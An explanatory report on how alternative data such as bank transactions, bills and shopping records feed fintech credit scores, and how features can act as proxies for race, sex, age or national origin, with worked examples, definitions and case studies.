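# Alternative data in fintech credit scoring: which data stand in for protected characteristics, and how domain knowledge and community participation can reveal it

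## What is alternative data, and how does a lender turn it into a score?

Alternative data is information that lenders use to judge credit risk but that isn't in a traditional credit bureau file. It includes bank transactions, rent and phone bills, schooling, jobs, phone use and how a person fills in an online form. Large banks use some of it, while fintech lenders, which take applications and decide on them mostly through software, often base their decisions on it. It gives lenders information about applicants who have never borrowed. But it can also lead to discrimination by proxy, which the World Bank lists among the main risks of digital credit. Where people shop, study or send money can reveal their race, sex, age, religion or national origin, even when the model is not given those facts.

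### The credit file and the people without one

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep credit files on most American adults. A file lists a person's loans and cards, the age of each account, how much of the available credit the person uses, whether payments arrived on time, and any collections, repossessions, foreclosures and bankruptcies. A formula turns the file into one number. In the FICO score, the best-known version, payment history carries 35% of the weight, amounts owed 30%, length of history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each, according to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025). To have a FICO score, a person needs at least one account that is six months old and one that a lender has reported on within the past six months. The score doesn't include income or savings, and rarely includes rent, so a solvent person can easily have no score.

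The most careful US count, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025), was published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. It estimates that 7.0 million adults (2.7%) had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8%, about 25 million, had a record that a standard commercial model could not score because it showed too little history or no recent activity. Kambara and Luce took a 2% sample of one credit bureau's files and removed suspected fragments of other files, as well as people who had died or lived outside the 50 states and Washington, DC. They then multiplied the remaining count by 50 and subtracted it from the Census Bureau's count of adults to estimate how many had no record.

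The 7.0 million is the result of a subtraction, so an error of 1% in the number of files, about 2.5 million people, would change it by more than a third. The CFPB has already made this kind of error. Its 2015 report estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010, and people quoted that figure for a decade, but the data omitted files that held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. The corrected number is 13.5 million. Most of the difference consists of people who had a file that couldn't be scored, so the correction barely changed the share of adults without a score in 2010, from 19.3% to 18.4%.

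A thin file is a credit record too short or sparse to support a reliable score. Counts of people with thin files depend heavily on the definition. Equifax found 62 million Americans with two or fewer credit accounts in 2022, whether or not a model could score them. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study from the nonprofit FinRegLab, also includes people with no file and reaches about 69 million, or 27% of adults. The Federal Reserve uses "thin file" only for the 25 million people with unscored records.

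Young adults, people on low incomes, and Black and Hispanic consumers are more likely than others to be in this position. An older CFPB breakdown, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Data in Financial Services* (2024), put the share without a score at 46% in low-income census tracts and 7% in upper-income ones, though it uses the uncorrected data. Immigrants can arrive with long credit histories that US bureaus don't have. Anita Chalkley, now a credit executive at the card issuer Synchrony, had trouble even getting her utilities connected when she came from Australia, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bigger data boosts financial inclusion at Synchrony* (2025). *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a study for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, puts the number of people worldwide without enough credit history to borrow at three billion.

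Lenders have long read bank statements by hand for mortgages and business loans. The labor cost too much for small loans. The Federal Reserve calculates that a $500 loan repaid in three installments at a 36% annual rate brings in about $30. Once software could read the statements, lending to people without credit scores began to look commercially viable.

### Five kinds of data

Singhal and ElShazly mapped 448 firms that use alternative data for credit scoring or lending. They worked mainly from the firms' public disclosures, which are better evidence of what data a firm collects than of how much weight its model gives that data.

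Bank transactions are the most common source, and about 82% of the firms mention transaction data of some kind. In rich countries, the applicant usually logs in to a bank account through a data aggregator, a company that passes the records to the lender with the applicant's permission. The largest institutions now use this data too. PYMNTS's *Cash Flow Data Lets Banks See Borrowers That FICO Scores Miss* reported that Chase and PayPal had both turned to the analytics firm Nova Credit for it. Where bank accounts are scarce, lenders use records of mobile money, which customers hold with a phone operator and transfer by phone. The Kenyan operator Safaricom has launched credit products based on its own records, and the Zambian lender Eshandi uses mobile money records to score loans averaging about $20. Records of money entering and leaving either kind of account are called cash-flow data.

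Rent, utility and telecom bills are a more limited source, partly because landlords and utilities traditionally reported only missed payments to the bureaus. Freddie Mac, the US mortgage company, estimates that 10% of renters have their on-time rent counted in their scores. Experian Boost lets consumers report up to two years of on-time rent, phone, internet and utility payments themselves. FICO Score XD uses telecom and utility records to score people whom the ordinary formula cannot. In Colombia, the Brilla program offers loans to utility customers based on their bill histories.

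Education and employment details mostly come from the application form. The prominent US case is Upstart, whose model for personal loans has used schooling and work history. According to the rating agency KBRA, partner lenders use the application process and model on Upstart's platform to make loans under their own standards. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* reports that loan originations rose 86% in 2025 and that the training data now hold more than 100 million repayment events. Lenders in poorer countries are more likely to use job data from a platform than a diploma. Gigmile in Nigeria builds credit histories from gig workers' earnings, and KarmaLife in India uses blue-collar workers' job records and feedback from their clients.

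Phones supply a fourth kind of data. About 20% of the mapped firms use phone metadata: call and text patterns, the age of the SIM card, and the apps on the handset. A lender can get this data through an app that asks permission to read the device, or from a network operator that shares its records. Location data can be obtained in the same ways. Vexi, a Mexican card issuer aimed at first-time borrowers, looks at typing patterns in its online forms. In the United States, regulators have steered banks toward financial data instead, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) calls data from devices and online behavior unsuitable for credit decisions at present. LexisNexis sells competing data, so it has a commercial interest in that view.

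Social and psychometric data attract the most curiosity, but the fewest lenders use them. Only 1.6% of the firms cite social media. About 10% use a mixed group of data that includes satellite images, farm data and psychometric tests, which are questionnaires meant to measure traits such as planning or honesty. They generally use these data in places with few other records. Zhima Credit in China draws on social data along with online shopping. Sub-K, an Indian lender to very small businesses, is piloting software that transcribes conversations with borrowers and rates their emotional tone. The Grameen Foundation's LedgerLink, in Uganda and Ghana, records savings, loan repayment and attendance at village savings groups, and uses no AI.

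It is hard to tell how much lending relies on alternative data. In a 2024 survey by Nova Credit, 90% of 125 US lending managers believed that alternative data would help them approve more good borrowers, and 43% were using it. In March, LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026) reported that most institutions it surveyed could not score between 20% and 49% of applicants on traditional data alone. That is well above the 12.5% of adults in the CFPB count. The difference between applicants and adults in general may partly explain the gap, but both surveys also come from companies that sell data. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (2026), a Federal Reserve System reprint from October, still describes many lenders as "exploring" it.

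### From bank account to interest rate

Ruth, a hypothetical applicant, is a 26-year-old home health aide who wants to borrow $2,000 to repair her car. She opened her first credit card only four months ago, so she has no FICO score. The lender asks to see her bank account instead. She picks her bank from a list, logs in and consents, and a data aggregator sends the lender a year of transactions, each with a date, an amount and a short description.

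Before a model can use raw transactions, someone has to turn them into features, the individual inputs to a score. In Zhao and Cochran's study, the aggregator had sorted each transaction into one of 64 categories, such as salary, rent or loan payment. The researchers then deleted matching debits and credits that fell within three days of each other across a person's accounts, so that a transfer from savings would not be counted as income, and looked for payments that recurred weekly, biweekly or monthly. They ended up with 1,976 features, although their simpler models typically kept only 10 to 20.

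Suppose Ruth's median monthly inflow is $2,900, her median monthly outflow is $2,700 and her balance is $1,350, and she overdrew the account on one day in the past year. These figures give three features: an expense-to-income ratio of 0.93 (2,700 / 2,900), a balance that covers 0.5 months of spending, and an overdraft-day count of 1.

The lender has already fitted a model to earlier borrowers whose outcomes it knows, which means that somebody had to decide what counts as a default. Zhao and Cochran counted a payment 90 days late, a write-off, a repossession, a foreclosure or a bankruptcy within 12 months of the account's opening. The traditional method, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total *z* into a probability. With invented weights, Ruth's total is

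z = −4.2 + (1.5 × 0.93) − (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 1) ≈ −2.9

and her predicted chance of default is 1 / (1 + e^2.9), or about 5.2%. Machine-learning methods such as gradient boosting replace the weighted sum with a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The output is the same sort of number.

Ruth's outcome now depends on the lender's cut-off. A lender with a cut-off of 3%, which Zhao and Cochran treat as likely for a cautious mainstream lender, refuses her and sends a notice of the principal reasons. A lender with a cut-off of 8% approves her and sets an interest rate. If that lender pays $6 a year for each $100 it lends, spends $4 on running costs and loses $70 when a borrower defaults without paying interest, it must charge Ruth about 14.4% to break even, compared with 11.6% for an applicant with a 2% risk. An estimate that overstates risk can therefore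 hurt approved borrowers too, by raising their interest rate.

Other lenders shorten the process. Eshandi scores applicants from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and automatically approves those above 0.9. Its system handled more than a million applications in 2024. Some small lenders use only a simple rule instead of a statistical model, such as requiring applicants to have bought more than $5 of airtime a month for six months.

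### Judging the score

Lenders usually judge a model first by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Suppose a model gives two defaulters risks of 9% and 4%, and three repayers risks of 2%, 3% and 6%. Of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the model orders five correctly. It misorders only the 4% defaulter and the 6% repayer, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

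Zhao and Cochran's logistic regression on bureau data alone reached 0.865. Adding cash-flow data raised it by 0.003, and switching to machine learning raised it by 0.018. Doing both raised it by 0.020 and, at the 3% cut-off, lifted approvals from 65.2% to 68.2%. The small gain from the new data is weak evidence about applicants like Ruth, because everyone in the sample already had both a loan and a bank account, and few had thin files.

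AUC depends only on how a model ranks borrowers. If every predicted risk were doubled, the AUC would stay the same, but every price the lender based on those predictions would be wrong. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual default rates, catches that error, but it needs to be checked within groups as well as overall. For example, if a model assigns a 5% risk to 200 borrowers and ten default, it is calibrated overall. But if eight of the ten come from one group of 100 borrowers and two from another group of 100, the second group pays for more risk than it poses.

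The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. If a lender approves 45 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Lenders often publicize a different figure that is easy to confuse with this ratio, the change in one group's approvals from one model to another. Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* states that its model approves 52% more Black applicants than a traditional seven-input model would, with race estimated from surname and location. A lender could go from approving 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants to approving 30 and 60, and announce a 50% gain for Black borrowers, while the ratio stayed at 0.5. Upstart's approvals rose by 41% overall, so Black applicants' approvals did rise by about 8% relative to the whole pool, but these percentages do not show how wide the remaining gap is.

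US law forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics, which under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act include race, sex, age, religion and national origin. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic or on a stand-in for it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to end liability for disparate impact. A low adverse impact ratio can be a sign of either disparate treatment or disparate impact, but it cannot show which features produced the gap between groups or whether the lender had a good enough reason to use them.

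## How can a score that never sees race or sex still act on them?

A lender can delete race and sex from its data and still produce scores that depend on them, because other features carry the same information. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. In a segregated city, for example, a postal code reveals a good deal about an applicant's ethnicity. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans and finds that people in one postal code tend to default. The bank has no data on skin color, but if the postal code correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there still harms people of that origin.

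Ignoring protected characteristics is called "fairness through unawareness", and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, rejected it as ineffective for this reason. Trying to predict a protected characteristic from the remaining data can show how much information about it survives the deletion. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, did this with a public dataset of German loan applicants. Their model predicted which applicants were 25 or younger with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

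Deleting the obvious stand-ins as well may not help much. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that if group membership predicts the outcome, and nothing else in the data captures the reason more directly, a model trained for accuracy will put weight on less obvious stand-ins. They call this "virtually inevitable", but their argument assumes a large supply of data and doesn't hold for every dataset. In *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), for example, a decision tree trained on a set of Japanese credit records with gender removed had, as a whole, only a weak association with gender.

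Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, tested whether removing race from a model's inputs eliminates racial differences in its predictions. They simulated mortgage data based on applications made in Boston in 1990, trained a model to predict default using 2,000 borrowers with about fifty variables each, and applied it to 2,000 others. Predicted default rates differed between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. Much of the difference remained when they removed race, and some remained even when they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race.

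But Gillis and Spiess built the simulation so that race had no effect on default beyond borrowers' other attributes. A model with those attributes couldn't improve its predictions by inferring race. So the gap in predictions that remained after they removed race came from differences in attributes such as income and debt. The gap is good evidence that removing race doesn't equalize predictions, but not that the model used a stand-in for race.

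### Simple and complex proxies

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that reveals a protected characteristic. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) call a proxy simple when one feature is enough and complex when it takes several.

In 1994 US census data, a person's relationship to the householder is a simple proxy for sex. Of the 19,716 people in the "husband" category, 19,715 were men. A simple proxy doesn't have to identify everyone's sex. The "own child" category in the same column was 45% female, so it reveals far less about sex. Marital status is a similarly partial proxy for sexual orientation in a country that bars same-sex couples from marrying. A credit model that gives married applicants higher scores there puts gay applicants at a disadvantage because they cannot marry their partners, although many straight applicants are unmarried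 too.

Weerts and colleagues illustrate a complex proxy with a school that once admitted only boys. Suppose it began to admit girls in 1995. Attendance alone is now weak evidence of an applicant's sex, because many younger graduates are women, and age alone is hardly evidence at all. But every graduate over 50 is a man. A decision tree can find this group by splitting first on school and then on age. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) uses "triangulation" to describe how combinations of ordinary credit features can reveal an applicant's group.

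Complex proxies are much harder to catch by inspection. A compliance officer can read a list of features and strike out "husband", but the 1,976 features that Zhao and Cochran built from bank and bureau records form almost two million pairs and far more combinations of three or more.

A feature that could reveal a protected characteristic doesn't necessarily affect anyone's score. Weerts and colleagues, building on Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), separate proxy capacity (how well a feature reveals the characteristic) from proxy use (how much it changes the model's predictions). A photograph of a face reveals skin color, but not every system that processes photographs uses that information. A credit model may likewise ignore a strong proxy that doesn't help predict default, or that adds no information beyond what better features provide. Proxy bias requires both capacity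 and use, because the model has to treat people unequally based on what a feature reveals about their group.

### A proxy at work

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan, and 200 of them belong to an ethnic group, G. The lender doesn't record ethnicity, but bank statements show which applicants shop at a certain grocery chain. The chain's customers include 120 of the 200 members of G and 40 of the other 800 applicants. Whether or not they shop there, 15% of the members of G default, and 5% of the other applicants do.

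The model has no column for G, so it can only compare the 160 shoppers with the 840 non-shoppers. Among the shoppers, 18 members of G default (15% of 120) and so do 2 other people (5% of 40). Their predicted default rate is therefore

(18 + 2) / 160 = 12.5%

Among the non-shoppers, 12 members of G default (15% of 80) and so do 38 others (5% of 760), which gives

(12 + 38) / 840 ≈ 6.0%

With a cut-off of 10%, the lender refuses every shopper and approves everyone else. It approves 80 of the 200 members of G, or 40%, and 760 of the 800 others, or 95%. The adverse impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42. Without the grocery feature, the model would have given all 1,000 applicants the average risk of 7% and the lender would have approved them all. The feature created the whole gap because 75% of the chain's shoppers belong to G, compared with 20% of all applicants.

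The lender would have reason to keep the feature because its usual measures improve. AUC rises from 0.5 to about 0.57, and the default rate among approved borrowers falls from 7% to 6%. The improvement comes entirely from information about ethnicity, but neither measure shows this. If both groups had defaulted at 7%, the feature would still have had the capacity to act as a proxy for ethnicity, but the model would not have used it that way, because it would have predicted 7% for shoppers and non-shoppers alike.

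The scores are also wrong for particular people in ways that an overall check would miss. Only 5% of the 40 shoppers outside G default, but the lender refuses them because they shop where members of G shop. The 80 members of G who shop elsewhere get loans priced for a 6% risk, though their actual default rate is 15%. Across all 200 members of G, the average predicted risk is 9.9%, compared with a true rate of 15%. The lender therefore refuses most of the group even though the model understates the group's average risk, and a lender that checked only calibration by group might conclude that the model favored G. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, warns that leaving protected characteristics out of a pricing model can contribute to unfair outcomes if the model is miscalibrated across groups.

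### The same gap from a different cause

Now suppose the feature is low income instead of the grocery feature, with the same counts, so that 120 members of G and 40 of the others have low incomes. This time the feature itself affects repayment, because people on low incomes run short of money before a payment is due. Suppose also that 22.3% of low-income borrowers default and 4.1% of the rest, whichever group they belong to. The overall default rates are again 15% for G and 5% for everyone else.

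| | Grocery feature | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in G, with the feature | 15% | 22.3% |
| Default rate in G, without it | 15% | 4.1% |
| Default rate among others, with the feature | 5% | 22.3% |
| Default rate among others, without it | 5% | 4.1% |
| Share of G approved | 40% | 40% |
| Share of others approved | 95% | 95% |

The approval rates are identical, and so are the two groups' overall default rates, so no one could tell from those figures alone whether the lender was using groceries or income. The two cases differ only in the first four rows, where the default rate within a group doesn't vary with the grocery feature but varies greatly with income. To fill in those rows, the lender has to know or estimate who belongs to G.

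In a causal diagram of the grocery case, one arrow runs from group membership to shopping at the chain and another runs from group membership to default, but no arrow connects shopping with default. In the income case, an arrow runs from group membership to income, and another from income to default.

The arrow from group membership to default stands for whatever lies between them that the lender hasn't measured, such as having fewer relatives who could help in a bad month. It doesn't mean that ethnicity itself makes people miss payments. Prince and Schwarcz's argument implies that a proxy loses its value once the lender has a more direct measure. If savings explained the whole difference in default between G and the others, the grocery feature would no longer predict anything once the lender added savings to the model.

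*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives an example with the same structure as the grocery case. Divorced people default more often than married people. A bank that leaves marital status out of its model may find that a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts predict default, but only because they are associated with divorce. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, neither feature explains any of the remaining variation in default.

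### Is income a proxy?

Hardly anyone would object to calling the grocery feature a proxy. Income is another matter, and the answer depends on which definition one accepts.

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination narrowly, as using a feature that is useful at least partly *because* of its link with the protected group. Their test is to add group membership to the model and see whether the feature still predicts as well. Income does, but the grocery feature doesn't. In their example, a life insurer charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Being in the Facebook group would be a proxy for genetic risk, because that risk is why it predicts claims. It probably wouldn't be a proxy for race, even if most of the people paying more were Black, because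 it would predict claims equally well among people of the same race.

The Federal Reserve's definition, as Sharma (2026) describes it in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, is narrower still because it requires the feature's link with the outcome to run *entirely* through the protected characteristic. This leaves a large loophole. If shoppers in each group defaulted half a percentage point more often than non-shoppers in the same group, the grocery feature would no longer count as a proxy, although nearly all of its predictive power would still come from ethnicity. Prince and Schwarcz's definition avoids this problem by including the words "at least in part".

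Sharma objects instead that the definition depends on the outcome. The same feature could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of something else, however clearly it reveals who belongs to the group. He would directly measure how well the feature reveals membership. (Sharma works for Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the method.) His approach would be convenient for a lender that uses the same features in many models, but it can't distinguish shopping at the chain from having a low income. In the example above, 75% of the people with either feature belong to G, so both reveal membership equally well. Separating them requires another criterion, which Sharma leaves to the lender's judgment about how strong a link to tolerate. He notes that practitioners accept credit scores even though they differ between demographic groups.

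Other definitions of a proxy could include income. Weerts and colleagues describe one that covers any causal consequence of the protected characteristic that "we choose to label as a proxy", which makes the label partly a moral decision. Income could qualify because, as Gillis and Spiess point out, it may reflect discrimination in the labor market. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, instead class income as a legitimate financial feature. They exclude ZIP codes and schools on the grounds that a legitimate feature must not be a "strong" proxy. Barocas (2019), in the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, concedes that there is no obvious way to decide how much correlation should cause concern, or how relevant a feature must be to excuse that correlation.

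*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) quotes a compromise under which a feature is illegitimate if it still correlates substantially with race after accounting for the fundamental causes of credit risk. But lenders can't observe those causes, such as reliability and financial stability, so they rely on approximations such as income.

A lender that drops the grocery feature loses only information about ethnicity, but one that drops income can no longer distinguish a borrower with a 22% risk from one with a 4% risk and has to treat both as 7%. That is a good reason to reserve the term "proxy bias" for cases like the grocery chain. This doesn't make the income gap any smaller or less important, but the gap raises a question of disparate impact, namely whether the lender's purpose justifies the harm.

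Features often both predict default and reveal a protected characteristic. Length of credit history, as Sharma notes, helps to predict default but also reveals age. Even income can act partly as a proxy. If members of an ethnic group with lower average income defaulted more often than other people *on the same income*, a model without ethnicity would attribute part of that difference to income and penalize low earners too heavily. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. Tschantz accordingly treats "proxy" as a matter of degree, with the word becoming more apt the more traits of a typical proxy a case has. Lenders seem to work in a similar way. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports that staff described asking both whether a feature has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and whether it correlates highly with a protected characteristic.

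### Unequal results without a proxy

A gap between groups can also arise when no feature stands in for group membership. A lender should consider four other common causes before blaming a proxy, although proxies can make some of them worse.

Some groups have noisier data. Suppose two groups have the same mix of applicants, half with a 2% risk of default and half with a 10% risk. Credit files for the first group are detailed enough to tell these applicants apart. Files for the second group are too thin, so the model gives everyone in it the average risk of 6%. With a cut-off of 5%, the lender approves half of the first group and nobody in the second. With a cut-off of 8%, it still approves half of the first group but all of the second. Noise can therefore lower or raise a group's approvals, but it always hurts the group's safest members, who are either refused or charged for a 6% risk when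 theirs is 2%.

Deleting race from a model's inputs can preserve errors in how it assesses minority borrowers. Gillis and Spiess discuss the possibility that credit scores are less informative about these borrowers, for example because credit bureaus treat loans from finance companies less favorably than loans from banks. A model could correct for this by giving the score less weight for minority borrowers, but it would need data that identifies them.

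Default labels can be biased too, because they reflect what the lender did as well as what the borrower did. If branch staff forgive late payments by customers they know but report everyone else's, two borrowers who paid equally late can be labeled differently, one as a repayer and the other as a defaulter. Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by changing some of a disadvantaged group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones in the training data, then checking the model against unaltered records. In US census data, where the model had to identify high earners, altering 20% of women's favorable labels widened the gap between men's and women's chances of being correctly identified from 8 percentage points to 21. In the German credit data, the corresponding gap between older and younger applicants grew from 7 points to 10 with 20% of labels altered, and to 25 with all altered.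 Results on the German data varied a lot from run to run, and only the increase to 25 was statistically significant.

The damage was generally greatest in datasets with strong proxies, and it shrank as Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the protected characteristic. A model can't reproduce only one group's false labels unless its features identify that group. Otherwise the error spreads to everyone, as it did in some of the datasets with weak proxies, where the advantaged group's results also got worse.

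A third problem is that lenders observe repayment only for people they approved, a limitation that Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge in their own work. If a lender once refused nearly all home health aides and made exceptions only for those with large savings, a model trained on those few loans, with no savings feature, would rate home health aides as very safe. If the lender had made no exceptions, the model would have to extrapolate from people in other jobs and might overestimate Ruth's risk. That second mistake is especially hard to correct, because applicants who are refused a loan can't show that they would have repaid it.

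Ceccon and colleagues found that having few members of a group in the training data mattered less than people often suppose. When they removed every applicant aged 25 or under from the German training data, the age gap barely changed. But removing a whole group is different from keeping only the members an earlier lender approved, so their result is much less reassuring about samples selected by past credit decisions than about small samples.

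Finally, data may be missing. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes Street Bump, an app that collected reports of bad roads in Boston from volunteers' phones. If fewer people in poor neighborhoods had smartphones, the city would receive fewer reports from those streets, however bad the potholes were. In credit scoring, the missing data may be payment records. Few American renters have their on-time rent on record, so a lender that wants to use rent has to decide how to treat everyone else. It could fill each blank with an average, treat it as a bad sign, or ask for another document. If members of one group more often pay in cash, treating blanks as bad signs lowers their scores even when they have never missed a payment. A model can also use the blank itself as a feature. If "no rent record" is more common in one group, that entry can stand in for membership in the group, as the grocery chain did.

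## What do bank transactions and household bills reveal besides ability to repay?

A bank statement shows whether enough money comes in to cover the bills, and the Federal Reserve considers such financial data the most promising alternative data for responsible lending. The same statement can show who employs the account holder, where she shops, which congregation she donates to and which country she sends money to. The way the lender builds its features determines how much of this reaches the model. A list of the places where she spends money can reveal her protected group almost directly, whereas monthly totals and balances reveal it only loosely, through differences in income and savings.

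### From a line on a statement to a feature

The description on a line of Ruth's statement is often an abbreviated shop name followed by a string of digits, so software first has to infer what the payment was for. Card networks give every merchant a four-digit code for its type of business, which helps with card purchases, but checks and transfers have no such code. The aggregator in Zhao and Cochran's study assigned categories with models it had built from millions of transactions. A mistake at this stage carries over into every feature that uses the category.

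The next step is to find regular income. Zhao and Cochran counted deposits as recurring only if they exceeded $50 and at least three similar ones arrived in a three-month period. They defined "similar" in three ways: the same amount, the same source in the description, or either one. The definition matters for someone like Ruth, whose hours vary. Paychecks of $690, $745 and $610 don't match by amount, but they match by source if her agency's name appears on each. If she works for several families who pay her by check, her deposits may not match by either, and the model will treat her as having money but no regular income.

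The narrowest spending group covered payments that are hard to avoid, such as rent and loans. The next group added utilities and insurance, the third added checks and card payments, and the last included all spending. Dividing the amount spent in one group by total spending gives that group's share. If Ruth spends $2,700 in total, including $1,100 on rent and loan installments, the share for the narrowest group is about 41%.

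Balances took more work because the aggregator recorded them only when it refreshed the account. The researchers calculated balances for the other days by adding or subtracting the transactions in between. To find overdrafts, they searched transaction descriptions for phrases such as "NSF FEE" (for "nonsufficient funds"). They counted the days with such fees but ignored the number and size of the fees, which could reflect what a bank charges and how often it resubmits the same check rather than the customer's behavior.

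### Totals and shops

The Federal Reserve separates summary data, such as the average balance, from transaction-level data, such as rent payments and discretionary spending. Transaction-level data includes features based on particular merchants or types of merchant, and these features carry most of the risk of revealing protected characteristics.

| Feature | What it can reveal | Evidence for the link |
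|---|---|---|
| Total income | Race or ethnicity, through differences in pay | Measured, and modest in Zhao and Cochran's sample |
| Age of the account | Age, or recent arrival in the country | Measured for length of credit history; plausible for bank accounts |
| Lowest monthly balance, overdraft days | Race or ethnicity, through differences in savings | Link between overdraft fees and financial hardship measured; link with race plausible |
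| Pension or welfare deposits | Age, or receipt of public assistance | Follows from what the payment is |
| Money sent abroad | National origin | Plausible |
| Donations to a congregation | Religion | Plausible, and probably strong for regular gifts |
| Medical payments | Pregnancy, disability or age | Plausible |
| Shops used | Ethnicity, religion, sex or age | Plausible, and probably varies greatly by shop |

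The evidence on account age comes from a study of ordinary credit scores. In 2007, Federal Reserve economists built a score from 300,000 credit records linked to demographic data from the Social Security Administration. FinRegLab's *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019) reports that versions of the score that neutralized demographic differences gave young people and recent immigrants slightly higher scores and older people slightly lower ones. The length of a person's credit history had partly stood in for age and immigration, although the economists judged that its own predictive value outweighed this. The Federal Reserve now lists the age of a bank account as the cash-flow counterpart of credit history length, so it is reasonable to guess that account age has a similar effect.

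Overdrafts track hardship closely, so lenders have reason to consider them. In a 2022 survey cited by the Federal Reserve, 46% of financially vulnerable households with a checking account had paid an overdraft or nonsufficient-funds fee that year, compared with 4% of financially healthy households. But 45% of those who had overdrawn said their latest overdraft involved a transaction of $50 or less, so a single overdraft may mean only that a paycheck arrived a day late.

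Deposits deserve as much attention as purchases because they can also reveal protected characteristics. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects people who receive public assistance, and a welfare payment identifies them directly. Retirement benefits similarly indicate age. Lenders help recipients when they count these deposits as regular income, but if they put the deposits in a separate category, they give their models a nearly perfect proxy for public assistance or age.

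It is hard to tell what merchant-level features add. Suppose Ruth sends $270 a month to her mother in Ghana. Her total spending already includes the $270, and her balance falls by as much as if she had spent it at restaurants. A separate feature for remittances helps predict default for a financial reason only if people treat remittances differently from other spending, for example by cutting them first, or not at all, when money is short. The feature could also predict default purely because it reveals national origin, as the grocery chain revealed ethnicity. To distinguish these explanations, a lender would have to compare people of the same national origin who do and don't send money home. Neither of FinRegLab's studies of consumer lending reports such a comparison for any kind of merchant.

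### Two card companies that judged customers by their shopping

In June 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued CompuCredit, which marketed Visa cards to people with poor credit records. Among other things, the FTC alleged that CompuCredit had promoted its credit limits without telling customers that it might cut them because of where they used the card. According to the complaint, the company's behavioral scoring model penalized spending on marriage counseling, tire repair, bars, pool halls, pawnshops and massage parlors. CompuCredit settled all the claims that December for at least $114 million in redress. The case was about deception, and the FTC did not allege that the model discriminated.

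Marriage counseling shows how hard such features are to classify. Couples who separate pay for two homes, so counseling could predict default for a financial reason. But most people who pay for counseling have a spouse or partner, so it also reveals something about marital status, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects. A score that penalizes counseling also penalizes couples who stay together as much as those who divorce.

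In late 2008, American Express cut an Atlanta businessman's credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. Its letter said that other customers who had used their cards where he had recently shopped had a poor repayment history. The company later denied singling out particular merchants. If the letter was accurate, he was in the same position as the 40 shoppers outside group G in the grocery example. Neither company published default rates by type of shop and group of customer, so we cannot tell whether the shops stood in for race or any other protected characteristic.

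### What cash-flow data added in 2018 and 2019

Zhao and Cochran's study, which JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded, is the most detailed public test of bank data in US consumer lending. A credit bureau matched its files to an aggregator's bank records through a loan that appeared in both, using scrambled identifiers. This produced 750,266 clean matches for people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. The researchers dropped 2,588 records without a credit score, 90,342 with unreliable bank data and 232,790 without six months of heavy use of a checking account. That left 424,546, of which 2.25% ended in default within 12 months. (A person who opened accounts in different months counts more than once.)

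The researchers built eight models by applying two methods, logistic regression and machine learning, to four sets of data. They tested the models on held-back accounts opened in three months, and weighted the approval figures to match the national distribution of new borrowers' credit scores. Using a conventional credit score alone gave an AUC of 0.866 and an approval rate of 65.2% at a 3% cut-off.

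| Data | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, machine learning | Approved at 3% cut-off, logistic regression | Approved at 3% cut-off, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow data only | 0.782 | 0.799 | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Credit score and cash-flow data | 0.870 | 0.872 | 66.3% | 65.6% |
| Bureau data only | 0.865 | 0.883 | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Bureau and cash-flow data | 0.868 | 0.885 | 65.7% | 68.2% |

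The models that used only cash-flow data approved the most people but were the least accurate. The machine-learning version approved about twice the share of eventual defaulters that the machine-learning models with bureau data did. FinRegLab's 2019 study, by contrast, found that cash-flow measures alone generally predicted about as well as traditional scores. The most likely reason is that the lenders in that study specialized in people whom traditional scores describe poorly, while the 2025 sample leaned toward borrowers with long records and good scores.

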